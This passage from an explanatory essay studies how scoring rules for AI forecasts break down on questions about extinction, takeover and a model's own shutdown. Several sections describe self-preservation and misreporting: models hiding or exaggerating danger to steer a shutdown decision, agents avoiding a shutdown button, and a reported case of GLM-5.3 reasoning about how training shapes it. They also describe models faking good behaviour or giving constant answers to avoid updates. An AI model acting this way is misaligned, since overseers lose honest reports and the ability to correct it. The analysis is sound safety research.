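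Extinction is a more extreme case than the closed company. Every resolved question about human extinction has correctly resolved "no", but a "yes" could never have entered the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on fifty past questions about whether humanity would go extinct in a particular year. Turtel and colleagues limit their model's forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Under that limit, the best-scoring answer to all fifty questions is 0.1%, whether the real risk was one in a million a year or one in fifty.

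A question about an AI takeover that leaves human survivors can have the opposite bias. If the deadline is 2040 and a researcher collects resolved questions in 2030, the collection will include this one only if the takeover has already happened.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which a researcher could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule would exclude the takeover question until 2040 and extinction questions permanently. Excluding them is better than training on fifty "no" answers because it doesn't directly train the model to answer zero, but it leaves the developer with nothing to train on.

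### Checking a model's forecasts against one another

A developer can test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other without knowing any outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The paper measures a violation by treating the forecasts as prices and calculating the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happened. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% narrowly fails the first of these checks.

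The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the check on conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier penalty. For all ten checks combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Some checks were poor guides to accuracy. For example, the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on questions generated from news articles.

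One program adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, removing the guaranteed profit. The forecasts improved on the consistency checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also measured guaranteed profits, using 15 models' forecasts of daily stock returns. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. If each bet paid a third of a dollar when won, a trader who bought the first two at the model's prices and sold the third would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

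Average profits ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least consistent. The models' Brier penalties differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention of a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, made one model's forecasts much less consistent. Asking that model about all 14 possible events at once removed almost all the inconsistency.

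Because their method doesn't require outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also test forecasts for single days two, five and ten years ahead. They told the models to assume that the stock would still be listed. That assumption is sensible for stocks, but a test that assumed humanity would survive would leave out extinction.

Consistency checks can't detect the distortion that missing outcomes cause, even if nobody states the assumption that humanity will survive. Probabilities conditional on survival obey all the ordinary rules of probability, so a model that reports only these probabilities can pass every check while giving extinction a probability of zero.

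Consistency checks also can't settle ordinary disagreements about the risk. Of the two forecasters who gave a major AI disaster a 20% chance, one arrived at a 2.8% risk of extinction and the other at 0.28%, and both are consistent. A check would catch the first only if she contradicted herself, for example by also saying that the overall risk was 1%.

Consistency may be more useful when combined with real outcomes. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to revise forecasts made by GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and broader or narrower versions. They gave the revising model GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group. On new questions, the revisions lowered the Brier penalty by 9.3% and the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent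 set removed all the inconsistency but lowered the penalty by only 2.8%.

Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning, without which the penalty fell by only 2.7%. The training also relied on recorded outcomes for the original questions. The generated questions were used only to make forecasts consistent and to keep the revised forecasts close to GPT-5.1's.

Training on outcomes can make long-range forecasts a little more consistent. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after forecasting training, a small model's violations on these checks fell by 15% on the profit measure and by 4% on a statistical one, but the model became worse at giving consistent probabilities to an event and its opposite.

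A method like this could use questions with known outcomes to give some information about the probability of extinction. If AI kills everyone by 2030, it has also killed at least a million people by then, so extinction can't be more probable than at least a million deaths. If a well-trained forecast gives a 3% chance that AI kills at least a million people by 2030, the chance that it kills everyone by then should be between zero and 3%. Even that upper limit may be slightly too low, since the training data can't include cases where nobody survived.

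### Scoring models against one another

The other substitute for outcomes is peer prediction, mentioned earlier as a way to pay people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Two models answer the same question. A third model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely the second answer is, first without seeing the first answer and then after seeing it. The first model's score is

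ln(probability after seeing its answer) − ln(probability before).

The first model scores 0.92 if the estimate rises from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. The models take turns in both roles.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. They also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, but that version requires many models drawn from the same population.

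Researchers tested the method on 37,079 exam-style questions in 85 subjects. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that estimated the probabilities had only 0.135 billion parameters and was not given the correct answers. Asking a model of that size, or one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

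The method worked better in some subjects than others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 across science and mathematics topics, 0.33 in other subjects and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured deception when two or three of them were deceptive, though the results were better with a smaller estimating model.

Exam questions suit peer prediction because the correct answer changes from one question to the next, and models that know the subject tend to find it independently. On extinction, the models may instead repeat the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of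 models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%.

When models agree this closely, peer prediction gives them little reward. Suppose the estimating model assigns an 80% probability to another model answering about 10%. After seeing one answer of 10%, it might raise that probability to 85%, which earns the answer a score of only 0.06. Now suppose one model answers 40% because it has found good evidence that the risk is that high. The estimating model might then lower its probability from 80% to 70%, which gives the better-informed model a score of −0.13. Training on these scores would discourage models from giving the most informative answer.

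### What models say about extinction and retirement

Kauk's November 2026 survey appears to be the only test that year of models' answers about extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Kauk asked about the two together, so there is no separate figure for a takeover with survivors. The estimates rose with the models' price, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive, but didn't depend noticeably on how long the models reasoned. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written.

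The survey shows that missing outcomes have not driven these models' answers to zero, but Kauk didn't test whether training on resolved questions lowers them. A researcher could test this by asking the same model the same questions before and after forecasting training. A sharp drop would be a warning, though even an unchanged answer of 10% might be wrong.

No published test seems to compare a model's stated probability of its own retirement with what happened. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead asks a model whether an organisation that is considering a replacement should make the switch. A model could favour being replaced and still be poor at predicting when it will happen.

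Forecasts of a model's retirement would be fairly easy to test, because developers publish the retirement dates of their models. But the questions would have to look far enough ahead. Anthropic announces dates before which it won't retire its current models, so a model could look up the answer to any question with an earlier deadline.

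## Rewards for a model whose answer can affect whether it is scored

A developer may consult a model's forecast of its own retirement before deciding whether to retire it. The forecast can then change both the outcome and whether the model is ever scored. Either effect can make a proper scoring rule reward a false report, even if the developer records every outcome. To see how, suppose that a model always gives the answer with the best expected score. Real models may not do this, and there is only a little recent evidence on whether they consider their own training at all.

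### The sign of the score

Adding a constant to every score usually doesn't change which report has the highest expected score. If an event has probability p, and a score takes effect with probability a when the event happens and b when it doesn't, adding C to every score raises the expected total by C(pa + (1 − p)b), whatever the forecaster reports. But if the report can change a or b, the increase depends on the report, so the constant can change which report is best.

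Suppose a developer asks a model in training for the chance that next month's safety test will find a serious fault in it. If the answer is 50% or more, the developer stops the training run before the test, and the model gets no score, which counts as zero. If the answer is lower, the test goes ahead and the model gets a score.

| Model's belief | Score | Expected score for an honest report | Best expected score |
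|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Minus the Brier penalty | −0.21 | 0, for any report of 50% or more |
| 30% | 1 minus the Brier penalty | 0.79 | 0.79, for reporting 30% |
| 70% | Minus the Brier penalty | 0 | 0, for any report of 50% or more |
| 70% | 1 minus the Brier penalty | 0 | 0.75, for a report just under 50% |

If every score is negative, the model does best by getting the run stopped, so it exaggerates a danger it estimates to be modest. Making every score positive instead rewards the model for keeping the run going, so it hides a danger it predicts. Adding a constant of 0.21 to the score would make a model that assigns the danger a 30% probability indifferent between stopping and continuing, but the constant would have to be 0.09 for a model that assigns it 10%. The developer would therefore need to know the model's probability before choosing the constant.

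Ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to behave like this. Turtel and colleagues' method subtracts the group's average from each score, so a constant cancels out as long as every answer receives a score. If the program leaves out unscored answers, they have no effect on the weights. The constant matters if the program counts a missing score as zero, or if the model plans ahead to get a high total.

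Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, and a related agent that already knows how its environment works. They define death as the point at which an agent stops receiving observations and rewards. For an agent that maximises its total reward, dying is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever. If no reward is ever negative, the agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. A designer can prevent this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it by the same constant.

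Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. For example, an agent might start by thinking it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. In the long run AIXI's estimate falls to zero, whatever the true risk. This applies only to risks the agent has taken, so an agent that has never jumped off a cliff doesn't conclude that jumping is safe. A model that forecast its own shutdown purely from its own experience would make the same mistake as AIXI, because it has never been shut down.

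### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a reward that gives an oracle, a system that only answers questions, nothing to gain from influencing people. Most of the time, people read the oracle's answer and the oracle gets no reward. On a few randomly chosen occasions, called erasure events, no one sees the answer. An automated system records it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

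Let e be the chance of an erasure event, and let p₀ be the probability of the event in question if nobody reads the answer. Under the Brier rule, the expected reward for reporting r is

−e[(r − p₀)² + p₀(1 − p₀)].

The oracle can't change e, because the choice is random, and it can't change p₀, because nobody reads what it wrote. Its best report is therefore p₀. Adding C to every score adds eC to the expected reward whatever the oracle reports, so the sign of the score doesn't affect which report is best. By the same argument, the best report for a quantity such as a company's profit is its expected value given that nobody reads the report.

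Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from erasure events, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still too low, because each company earned 30% more than forecast. An oracle that perfectly predicted what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast would still have an average squared error of about 19 on its published forecasts.

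A forecast of shutdown could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being shut down if nobody reads its forecast, but a 10% chance if a developer reads it, because the developer will fix the problem. The oracle reports 40%, which is a useful warning but a poor estimate of the chance of shutdown once the developer has read it.

The developer must also be willing to go without some answers. If it responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading that answer, the first oracle's best report takes the second one's influence into account. Erasures also have to be common enough to learn from. If one question in a hundred is an erasure, 1,000 training scores take 100,000 questions. Hiding the answer to a question about a serious danger could itself do harm.

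Erasure events don't help when the forecast event removes the scorer, because the automated scoring system has to survive that event and the reward has to reach the model. An oracle that assigns a 20% probability to a takeover still does best by reporting 2.6%, given the observation probabilities in the earlier takeover example. For extinction, its best report is still zero. After a takeover, whoever is in control might also alter the scoring system, and the argument for honesty requires a system that nobody can manipulate.

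### When the forecast moves the event

If people always read the forecast, honesty needs a different definition. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. The fixed point for the company that would earn 6 on its own is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

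Fixed points are not usually the best reports. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works this out for a forecast that pulls the event's probability towards itself. If the probability would otherwise be p, a report of r changes it to αr + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. Reporting p is then a fixed point. But when α is below one half, the report with the best expected Brier score is

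p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest value between 0% and 100%.

| Probability without influence | Best report if α = 1% | If α = 5% | If α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 30% | 29.8% | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 100% |

Suppose a developer is slightly more likely to shut a model down when the model reports a higher probability of shutdown, and the model is scored either way. If p is 30% and α, the strength of this influence, is 20%, a report of 23.3% lowers the chance of shutdown to 28.7%. The report is then about five points too low, but the expected penalty still falls from 0.210 to 0.207 because the outcome is easier to predict. The distortion is proportionally largest for small probabilities. An influence of only 2% makes zero the best report for any probability up to about 1%.

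When a warning prompts people to act, a forecaster can score better by exaggerating the danger. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if the forecast is zero, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. A forecast of 26.7% would match the resulting chance, but the forecaster scores best by reporting 32.5%, which lowers the chance to about 24%. The higher forecast scores better because the extra precautions make the disaster less likely and so easier to predict.

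Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem in general. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also show that under the Brier rule, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the forecast's influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the warning example, the influence is one half and the distance is 17.5 points, so the limit is about 9 points, which equals the actual gap.

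For a yes-or-no question, an organiser who knows how strong the influence could be can choose a rule that makes the gap as small as she likes. But every such rule penalises mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where the organiser would have to reward an expert with millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. The rule can also favour one fixed point over another. In their example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-consistent, and a forecaster rewarded in this way would choose 10% or 90%.

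If a question has three or more possible answers, such as whether a developer will shut a model down, retrain it or leave it alone, no proper rule can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five possible answers, the gap under the Brier rule was typically about 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

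A developer can avoid this incentive by training the model in rounds and treating the outcomes of each round as given. If p is 30%, α is 20% and the model first forecasts 50%, the event happens 34% of the time. The developer then trains the model to forecast 34%, after which the event happens 30.8% of the time, and the forecasts soon settle at 30%. The model is never rewarded for making the event more predictable. However, this method requires many similar events with recorded outcomes, and if there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the model reaches.

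Chan suggests punishing misreports. If an auditor imposes an expected penalty of five times the squared gap between the report and p, the best report in the 30% example rises from 23.3% to 29.3%. A larger penalty moves the best report closer to p but never all the way, because the penalty for a very small misreport is negligible compared with the gain from influencing the event. Chan's solution is to replace the accuracy score with a fixed reward minus the audit penalty, which makes p exactly the best report.

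An audit can take place before the event, so in principle this would work for extinction too. But it assumes that misreports are more likely to fail an audit the further they are from p, which requires the auditor to have some independent evidence of p. For a bank's economic forecast, an auditor could demand internal documents. Chan is unsure how to impose the penalty on an algorithm. In training, a developer could subtract it from the score, but would still need evidence of what the model believed.

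### A separate forecast for each decision

A forecast often affects an event only by changing somebody's decision, and the developer can then ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example about COVID-19. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and a lower one lets it happen. The forecaster can instead correctly say that a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. They show that, if we know only which variables influence which, correct forecasts for each decision are guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast influences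 the event only through the decision.

The forecaster may still have a reason to lie about options that nobody will choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from Othman and Sandholm that fits a choice between two ways of retraining a faulty model. A thorough method has a 50% chance of fixing the fault and a quick one has a 25% chance. The developer asks a forecaster about both and chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the developer chooses the thorough method, and her expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If she says 20% for the thorough method and 25% for the quick one, the developer chooses the quick one, and her expected score rises to −0.56 because that method's outcome is easier to predict. Her false forecast is never tested, since the developer doesn't use the thorough method. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules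 can't prevent this kind of steering in general.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, each receiving her own score minus the average of the others'. For each method, the developer believes the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster now says 20% for the thorough method while her rival honestly says 50%, the developer still chooses the thorough method, and she expects to lose 0.22. If she exaggerates the quick method's chance to 90%, the developer chooses the quick method, and she expects to lose 1.19. Whenever no forecaster can gain by changing her report, the developer takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions can still be somewhat wrong.

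The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also ran a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which models learned directly from how their forecasts changed the decision. Models trained alone became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, while models trained to compete improved on both measures. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned.

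Competition also keeps the sign of the score from giving equally well-informed forecasters a reason to seek or avoid scoring. Each expects a total of zero, which is what they would get if nobody scored them. A better-informed forecaster expects a positive total and would still prefer to keep the contest going. Missing outcomes are still a problem because, if only survivors can apply the scores, both competitors do best by giving extinction a probability of zero.

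Another remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Her interests then match the developer's, so she has no reason to steer the developer towards a worse action. The developer can add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. Boeken and colleagues prove that this combination makes honest forecasts for the chosen action strictly best for the forecaster. The developer must be able to put a number on how good each outcome is, and must know the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions.

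Payment by results has an unusual advantage on questions about extinction. If the developer values extinction at zero and every better outcome above zero, a forecaster who receives nothing after extinction has received the correct amount, so she still has a reason to recommend the safest action. But payment by results alone rewards forecasts that lead to the right choice, even if their probabilities are inaccurate, and nobody would be left to pay the accuracy bonus after extinction.

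Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the forecaster's error, so that she gains nothing by making events more predictable. Suppose a developer makes the same decision about n similar models, after which a share m of them fail. If the forecast was f, the penalty is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the squared gap that is due to chance. With a forecast of 30% and four failures among ten models, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.027, or −0.017. A single penalty can be negative, but the average penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so an honest report gives the lowest average. The method needs at least two cases for each decision, so it could work for the retirement of many specialised models but not for extinction.

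### Compensation for being shut down

In the safety test example, the model steered the developer because it received a reward of zero if the developer stopped the run. The developer could instead give a stopped model the reward it would have expected if the run had continued. Researchers call this *utility indifference*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, derive the compensating reward to give an agent when its designer replaces one reward function with another. It equals the most the agent could have expected under the old function, minus what it now expects under the new one. They prove that the agent then does whatever is best under the old function until the change and under the new function afterwards. It therefore has no reason to prepare for the change.

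Suppose a model expects to earn 80 points from future scores if it stays in service and none if the developer shuts it down. Awarding it 80 points on shutdown makes it indifferent between the two outcomes. If the developer awards only 60, the model still loses 20 by being shut down and has a reason to give a reassuring forecast. If the developer awards 100, it has a reason to give an alarming one. The award has to match what the model expects to earn by staying in service, even if that expectation is wrong.

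Those expectations are hard to learn from the model itself. In the safety test, a model that believes the probability is 30% expects a reward of −0.21 if the run continues, so it should also receive −0.21 if the run stops. If the developer calculated this reward from the model's report r, as −r(1 − r), a model could report 100%, get the run stopped and receive zero, as before. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate, perhaps based on the model's penalties on similar questions.

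Even a small error in the payment might matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent with any preference for staying on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one with any preference for being shut down will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the result, not whether it interfered. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. A model with a preference against false reports in themselves could still report honestly if the payment were slightly wrong. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far make models perform worse.

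The developer must also choose the right moment from which to calculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that awards the system the score it expects once it has reached the point where somebody could press the shutdown button. Suppose a model expects 80 points once the developer has begun a review that might end in shutdown, but 90 if no review takes place. Awarding 80 makes it indifferent to the result of the review, but it still gains 10 by avoiding the review, perhaps by giving a reassuring forecast. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, which is 90 in this example.

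Compensation also has a side effect on forecasts. According to *Human Control* (2023), an agent with this kind of compensation behaves as if nobody could ever tell it to shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related result, that an agent acts as if an event were impossible if it can't influence the event and receives a fixed amount when it happens. Suppose a model receives C if the developer shuts it down and −r² if not, where r is its forecast of shutdown. Its best forecast is zero, regardless of what it believes or how large C is.

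The developer therefore has to score the forecast even after a shutdown, and also make up for the future scores the model loses. If the model receives C − (1 − r)² after a shutdown, and otherwise −r² plus future scores that it values at C, its expected total is C minus the ordinary Brier penalty. A model that can't affect the decision then does best by forecasting honestly. One that can affect it no longer loses anything from shutdown itself, but still gains by making the decision easier to predict. In both cases the developer must be able to deliver a score to a model it has shut down.

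### Whether models consider their own training

These incentives matter only if a model considers what its answers will cause. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, argue that a model trained on outcomes its answers could not affect will keep acting as if its answers have no effect, even when people start to use them. Hudson is less confident, because a model might learn to search for answers that will score well. Even if it was trained only on past events, it might also start influencing future ones once it knows it can.

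In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. In transcripts from standard tests, for example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training.

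GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how tasks are graded, which models pick up while training for reward. OpenAI has found that a model reasoning this way may realise it is in a safety test and still be wrong about which answer earns the reward. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the model understands the rule. A model that wrongly thought its graders wanted reassurance would understate its chance of being shut down even under such a rule.

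The GLM-5.3 transcripts came from standard tests of behaviour, so they don't show whether the model would misstate a probability in a forecast, or how often it would do so when asked about its own shutdown.

Suppose a model believes it has a 70% chance of being shut down, but expects its graders to reward a lower number. It might give the lower number simply to get the reward, or because it reasons that a poor score would lead training to change something it values, such as its honesty. A developer who saw only the answer couldn't tell which reason the model had.

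A model that wanted to protect its current goals would pose a different problem from one that wanted a high score. When a training program subtracts the group's average from each score, eight identical answers to a question all receive zero and leave the weights unchanged. A model protecting its goals could therefore avoid an update by giving the same number every time, whether or not it believed the number, and no scoring rule would correct this.

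A developer could look for either kind of behaviour by asking a model how likely it is to be retired and telling it in half of the trials that its answer will be used to train it. A consistent difference between the two sets of answers would show that the model changes its forecast when told the answer will be used for training. The developer would still have to find out why, and which forecast matched the model's actual estimate.

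## Whether payment matters and whether skill carries over

Researchers can run a similar comparison on people by rewarding some forecasters and not others. If the two groups give similar forecasts, a reward that no one could collect after extinction probably distorts forecasts very little, and fixing it would help little. But an honest forecast of extinction is useful only if the forecaster has some skill at that kind of question, and people who forecast elections and oil prices well may not have any.

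### Real money and play money

In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls a bet with the economist Justin Wolfers, who thought markets forecast better when traders risk their own money. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a play-money market. To settle the bet, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, in *Prediction Markets*. They recorded both markets' prices at noon on the day of each of 208 American football games.

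| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Mean logarithmic score | −0.631 | −0.631 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, whereas traders on NewsFutures could get rich only by forecasting well.

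The play money had some value, because the richest players could bid it for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Football fans also often see betting odds, so NewsFutures players could have copied the opinions of people betting real money. The large exchanges don't appear to offer a contract on extinction, so forecasters would have no such odds to copy.

Results from other subjects conflict. *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events other than sports. Servan-Schreiber reports the opposite for four political events in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. His own play-money market, Hypermind, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more than Betfair, both real-money markets.

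Four events is a very small sample, and he chose them because they were hard to predict. Choosing surprising outcomes favours whichever market gives long shots the higher price. Suppose one market prices every long shot at 30% and another at 20%, and one in five of them wins. The second market is better calibrated, but the first will look better to anyone who checks only the long shots that won.

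More money in a market doesn't always make it more accurate either. In Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company analyzed thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, the heavily traded ones were more accurate. Among shorter contracts, there was no significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. He couldn't compare the exchanges with Manifold or Metaculus, because too few of their questions overlapped.

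People can also forecast well without trading. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities for 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. However, teams' stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for over- or underconfidence. Stated probabilities had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for questions about the distant future. But the organisers ranked everybody on performance, traders by their earnings and the others by their Brier scores, so the experiment compared two formats and did not test whether payment matters.

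Trading may not help, in part because traders have to decide how much to bet. A forecasting researcher writing in Scientific American found that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily, which can add noise to prices. In theory, other traders should correct such errors. *Prediction Without Markets* gives the standard argument that if a poll of experts were known to beat a market, somebody could profit by trading on the difference until it disappeared. But a trader who thinks the price of an extinction contract is too low can't make that profit by waiting for the outcome.

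### A test of honesty

None of these studies gave traders a good reason to misreport. Traders betting on a football game do best by using their real beliefs, whether they want money or want to be right. If real money doesn't improve accuracy, that may be because traders care little about money or because they are already trying as hard as they can. Only the first explanation suggests that they would also ignore a reward for understating the risk of extinction.

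There is some evidence that even small prizes affect effort. In the earlier experiment on reciprocal scoring, people who competed for accuracy prizes forecast better than the unscored group. But those prizes also rewarded honesty, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a prize rewards a false answer.

An experiment on ordinary questions could test this directly. Researchers could ask participants to forecast whether certain events will happen within a month, and tell a randomly chosen half that their forecasts will always count. They would tell the other half that a forecast always counts if the event doesn't happen, but has only a 10% chance of counting if it does. Someone in the second group who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening would get the best expected score by reporting 2.4%. The researchers could repeat the comparison with prizes ranging from nothing to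 several hundred dollars.

If both groups gave similar answers whatever the prize, the distortion would hardly matter for forecasters like these. If the second group's answers fell towards 2.4% as the prize grew, fixing the incentive would be worthwhile. If individual answers to a question have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study with about 140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

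The answer might still differ between polls and markets. If one forecaster in ten enters zero to collect points, the median of a poll barely changes, but in a market those forecasters could move the price a long way if they had enough money.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

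Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

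For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used shadowing, the version of reciprocal scoring in which forecasters also give their own answers. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, participants' scores depended on how well they predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers. Participants could therefore state their own beliefs about extinction without losing points, but they gained nothing directly by making those beliefs more accurate.

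| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

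The question on AI counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, and only 29 AI experts answered it. For each particular danger, the table gives the median forecast of the experts on that danger.

The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar dangers, where experts should have given a higher figure if they simply exaggerated every small probability. Karger points out that forecasters can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from millions of years of evidence. The two groups disagreed where there was no such record.

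Months of argument changed little. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that the statistical test behind this result is reliable, because the forecasts weren't independent, and thinks that news during the tournament may have reassured the experts.

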